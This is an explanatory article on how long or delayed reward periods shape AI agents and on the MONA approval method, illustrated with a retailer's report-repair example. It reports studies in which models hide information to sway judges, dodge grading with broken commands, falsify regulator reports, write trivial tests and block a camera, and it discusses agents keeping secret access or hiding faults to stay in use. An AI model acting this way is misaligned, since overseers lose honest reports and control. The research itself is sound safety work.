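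An agent can learn to benefit later periods even when its trainers mean to grade each period separately. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Trainers who treat each day as an episode would expect it to take the point, and simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, do learn this. But Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that another method, Q-learning, sometimes taught agents to give almost 90% of the time. Q-learning tracks the average reward that has followed each action. Agents that usually gave points also usually received them from the day before, so Q-learning associated giving with higher reward.

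Checking the nightly report again in week 4 extends the agent's graded period to that week if a developer feeds the result back as reward. If the retailer uses the result only to decide whether the report needs repair, the graded period still ends on Friday.

Using the result to choose between models also lengthens the graded period, but the effect is usually weaker. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. This favours any agent that sacrifices earlier games to win the last, although the training itself never rewards the sacrifice. Similarly, a developer who releases whichever of ten models wrote the longest-lasting repairs would favour anything that made those repairs pass in week 4. Even a check meant only for information can have this effect slightly if the developer keeps adjusting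 the training until the results improve.

Selection may also favour models that hide their faults. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research describes a possible model whose goal is to stay in use, and which will give up reward to do so. If developers withdraw every model with visible faults, such a model can stay in use by hiding its own. The post reports no experiment that tests this theoretical argument.

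A short graded period doesn't guarantee that a model will have only short-term goals either. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. The model could instead learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time, because both goals can earn the same reward in training. A deadline check doesn't reward the agent for influencing later events, but training could still produce a model with goals that concern them.

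### Passing in week 4 without durable work

An agent needs a way to reach a later evaluator, and some idea of what will sway it, to influence its judgement. The retailer's agent has both if a manager judges the report by reading its output. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that models can learn to do this. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to summarise invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality. The decision to accept or reject depended only on the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time. Nationality indicated it every time, because the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

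In one version, a second model made the decisions, and the first model's reward depended on them. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which swayed those decisions. The second model's weights were fixed, so the two couldn't have developed a code together. The experiment shows that a model can learn to steer a later judge, but the judge was a language model that decided right after reading the summary, not a person looking at results a month later.

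An agent can also avoid being graded if it can tell which attempts the grader leaves out. Jackson and colleagues saw this while training Cursor's Composer on responses from people using the live product. They originally discarded any attempt in which Composer gave an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to give broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The researchers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Over a four-week wait, an agent might have more ways to avoid being graded, for instance by marking the nightly report as retired so that the check skips it.

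To hide a fault, an agent must control the records that the later grader reads. In one test from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. As in the broken-promise test, the honesty of a late version of OpenAI's o3 depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is fairly direct evidence that models will hide faults when they expect a reward for it, but the test didn't vary how long the fault had to stay hidden. A longer wait makes hiding a fault more valuable. It also makes hiding harder, because the retailer's buyers have four weeks to notice a missing shop.

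To patch its work after Friday, an agent needs a login that still works or a program that runs by itself, and some way to learn that the report has broken. An agent that can mend a patch just before a known check has less reason to build a durable fix, and one that secretly leaves itself a way back in also creates a security hole. The case for this risk is mostly theoretical. Carlsmith, in *Why focus on schemers in particular?*, expects agents that seek reward within an episode to try to seize control of the reward process if that would earn them more before the episode ends. No published experiment appears to have shown a coding agent keeping access to improve a later grade.

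The danger of a long graded period therefore depends on how much the agent can do during it, as well as on its length. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, and argues that seizing control is a realistic way to score well only if the episode contains enough actions. An agent that runs a company's systems for a year under one final grade has both a reason to seize control and many chances to try. The retailer can reward the agent for week 4 but cancel its access on Friday, so that the agent has a stake in the following month but can take no further actions. The agent could still plant something in the program before Friday or rely on another copy of the model to help it, so the retailer would also need someone to read the code and limit what other agents can change.

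### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to reward far-sighted work without waiting for the results. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step can earn credit for rewards that arrive much later, including rewards that the agent obtained by cheating. MONA instead adjusts each step, i, to raise

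rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the step's own reward, and Aᵢ is its approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model.

Suppose the retailer's agent asks for a temporary database key. The overseer reads the request, considers what will happen when the key expires, and gives low approval. Training applies this score to the request immediately and treats the agent's next step separately. If the report later passes a check, the request for the key gets none of the reward for passing.

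Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. Here, an agent has an incentive to control anything through which its action can affect its reward. Under MONA, the agent can still gain by making a step look better to the overseer than it is, but not by arranging to cheat several steps later.

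### A model that writes its own tests

The paper tests MONA in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash receives a small programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores each test for validity and correctness, but not for whether the tests cover the whole problem. The agent earns a reward for the share of tests its code passes, with a small penalty for length. The reward for tests counts only a tenth as much as the reward for code, so the agent can increase its total reward by writing correct but very easy tests.

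After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way responded to a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and returning a fixed answer. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and used Python's sorting function.

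Farquhar and colleagues trained each version ten times on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. The ordinary version earned more reward on average but did worse on held-out tests. Both versions were rewarded by the same rules, so the difference came from whether the reward for code could influence how the model learned to write tests. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

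The second setting is the loan task, with one model writing the summary and making the decision. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on nationality without a monitor detecting it, and to score almost perfectly. With MONA, it got about 70% of decisions right, which is the best possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

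The ordinary model may have concealed information partly out of habit. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone of the summary.

The third setting is a board of 16 squares on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then get both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the original researchers' data for a small neural network. In those data, ordinary training produced this cheat 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

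Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised in this game. Looking further ahead made it better at the task but more likely to cheat. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead before it began to cheat. This is the most direct evidence that a longer horizon can create new ways to cheat. However, the horizon here is measured in the agent's own moves. A four-week wait after the agent has lost access to the system adds no moves, so the result applies more closely to an agent that stays on to maintain its work.

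### Could an overseer reward durability?

Nobody appears to have used MONA to make code last longer, but the earlier example shows how it might work. The whole repair would count as one step, and the approval would be the value that an overseer expects the retailer to get from it over 26 weeks. If the overseer judges both methods correctly, the agent scores 74 + 219 = 293 for the durable fix and 91 + 80 = 171 for the patch. The agent therefore chooses the durable fix, and nobody has to wait until week 26 to score the repair.

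If the overseer can't tell the patch from the fix and assumes both will last equally long, the patch's lead grows from 17 points to 29. The agent then scores 91 + 231 = 322 for the patch, because the patch is slightly more likely to pass on Friday. The fix scores higher if the overseer recognises more than about 19% of patches, but that may not last, because training also favours whichever kinds of patch the overseer misses.

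No overseer can foresee some faults, such as breakage from a redesign that the till supplier hasn't yet thought of. An agent can also disguise faults within a single step, and MONA doesn't help with this. In the test-writing task, the researchers sometimes saw the model special-case its tests with a long list of conditions, though the penalty for length made this a poor strategy.

The method can also reject good work, because a MONA agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can recognise. An unusual repair that would last for years may earn little approval. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current systems probably didn't need MONA, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They intend MONA for much more capable systems, whose cheating people might not be able to detect.

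### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues warn that developers can undo the method's benefit if they try to improve the overseer's guesses by showing it what happened later. Their loan experiment with the fixed second model tested this. The approval for each summary came from the decision that followed it, and the cheating returned. At the extreme, an overseer that waits for all the results and then works out each step's contribution has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

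They therefore disagree with *RLHS*, the study that trained chatbots on simulated purchases. They acknowledge that hindsight can correct a single misleading answer, but consider foresight safer for systems more capable than people. The loan experiment is a harsh test of hindsight, however, because the researchers designed its outcomes to reward the wrong thing. If the retailer compares the report with the tills' own totals, it grades the agent on a later result that is much closer to what it wants, so the agent has less to exploit.

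Better predictions carry a similar risk. Carlsmith points out that rewarding a perfect prediction of an outcome has the same effect on training as rewarding the outcome. If the overseer predicts only whether the report will pass in week 4, it will approve a trick it expects to work. It needs to predict whether the report will be useful to the retailer, and disapprove of any step that would merely fool the check.

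Follow-up work from 2026 is only a small start on building such overseers. Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera game with a learned one, using one model to estimate the chance of intended behaviour and another to estimate the chance of cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned approval prevents it, because an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat.

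Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026) proposes a way to get long-range predictions from a model that pursues only near-term rewards. On Friday, the model would predict the forecast it will make a week later about whether the report will still work in week 26. That later forecast would grade Friday's, the next week's would grade that one, and so on until the actual result graded the last. Each forecast is graded after only a week, but over many rounds information from week 26 can still reach the earlier ones. A developer could use such a forecaster as the overseer, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that a powerful predictor may foresee that a cheat will succeed but not flag it as a cheat.

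### Comparing the options

| Option | Reason to make work last | Reason to influence later events | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline check | Only if the check measures durability | None from the reward | Misses faults that arise later |
| Delayed reward | Strong until the last possible check | Strong over the same period | Rewards any way of passing |
| Foresighted approval | As good as the overseer's foresight | Only in ways the overseer approves | Misses unforeseen or disguised faults |
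| Later checks for information only | None | None, unless the results affect which model stays in use | Finds faults without discouraging them |

The developer could combine the last two options by rewarding the agent on Friday based on an overseer's approval, then using later checks to find out what the overseer missed. If several reports failed in March because of temporary keys, the overseer could start asking about end dates.

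It matters how the overseer learns this. A person who understands why the keys failed can look for the same cause in new work and still judge each repair on its merits. If the developer instead automatically trained a scoring model on which repairs had survived, that would come close to deriving approval from outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues rule out. If a repair had survived because it hid its faults, training on it would lead the model to give high scores to other repairs that hide their faults.
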